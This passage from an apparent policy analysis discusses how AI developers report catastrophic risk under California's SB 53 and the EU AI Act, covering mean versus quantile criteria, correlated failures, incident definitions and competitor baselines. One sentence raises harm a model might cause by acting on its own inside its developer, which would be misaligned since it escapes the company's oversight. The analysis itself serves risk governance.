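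The law also covers internal use, the only kind of use that is acceptable under the expected-harm calculation. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The exposure factor for internal use counts only misuse by insiders, break-ins and theft of the model. It leaves out harm that a model might cause by acting on its own inside the company, so the figure of under $0.01 billion isn't enough to establish whether internal use is safe.

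The code of practice for the EU AI Act requires risk modeling and risk estimation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those are. A developer could presumably report a mean, a quantile or an exceedance probability.

### What a harm report would have to contain

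Some rules already require a company to explain in a report why it went ahead with a release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If the explanation gives only a mean, readers who prefer another criterion can't check the decision. For the weak filter, the report should therefore include more than the mean of $100 million a year. With one more line, it could state that the harm is $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $9,010 million in the other. Readers could then calculate the mean, any quantile, any tail average and the chance of exceeding any limit. Real harms take more than two values, so a full report would need a curve or a table.

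| Criterion | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Mean harm | The frequency and average harm of each kind of incident, and the assumed cap or tail index |
| Limit on single incidents | The yearly frequency of incidents above each size |
| Quantile of yearly harm | The distribution of the yearly total, including how far failures occur together |
| Tail average, or a penalty that grows faster than harm | The same distribution all the way out to the largest possible harm |
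| Minimax regret, using means or quantiles across evaluation samples | The mean loss of every available safeguard in each state, the probability of each test result in each state, and the decision rule the company fixed before testing |
| Bayesian versions | All of the above that apply, plus the probability of each state before testing |

The requirement about failures that occur together is easy to overlook because, as with safeguards F and T, it affects the quantile of the total but not the mean. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified. Even a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that might be related.

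Regret compares the chosen safeguard with those the company turned down, so calculating it requires figures that companies have little reason to publish. If a company reports only on the filter, readers can learn that the mean loss is $100 million when the filter is weak, but not that vetting would have avoided $70 million of it.

A report would also have to define what counts as one incident. If a worm does $100,000 of damage to each of 20,000 companies, an analyst could count 20,000 small losses or one loss of $2 billion. The expected total harm is the same either way, but only the single $2 billion loss meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. Insurance researchers such as Henderson and colleagues deal with this by grouping claims that share a cause.

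Finally, a report has to specify the baseline for comparison. Anterola and colleagues use a world without AI, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and attackers need only one of them. Once the first company releases its model, the second adds almost no harm under any of the criteria by releasing its own. If each company expects the other to go ahead, both can report a negligible increase in risk and release their models, although neither release would have been acceptable by itself. Koessler and colleagues warned of this in 2024.
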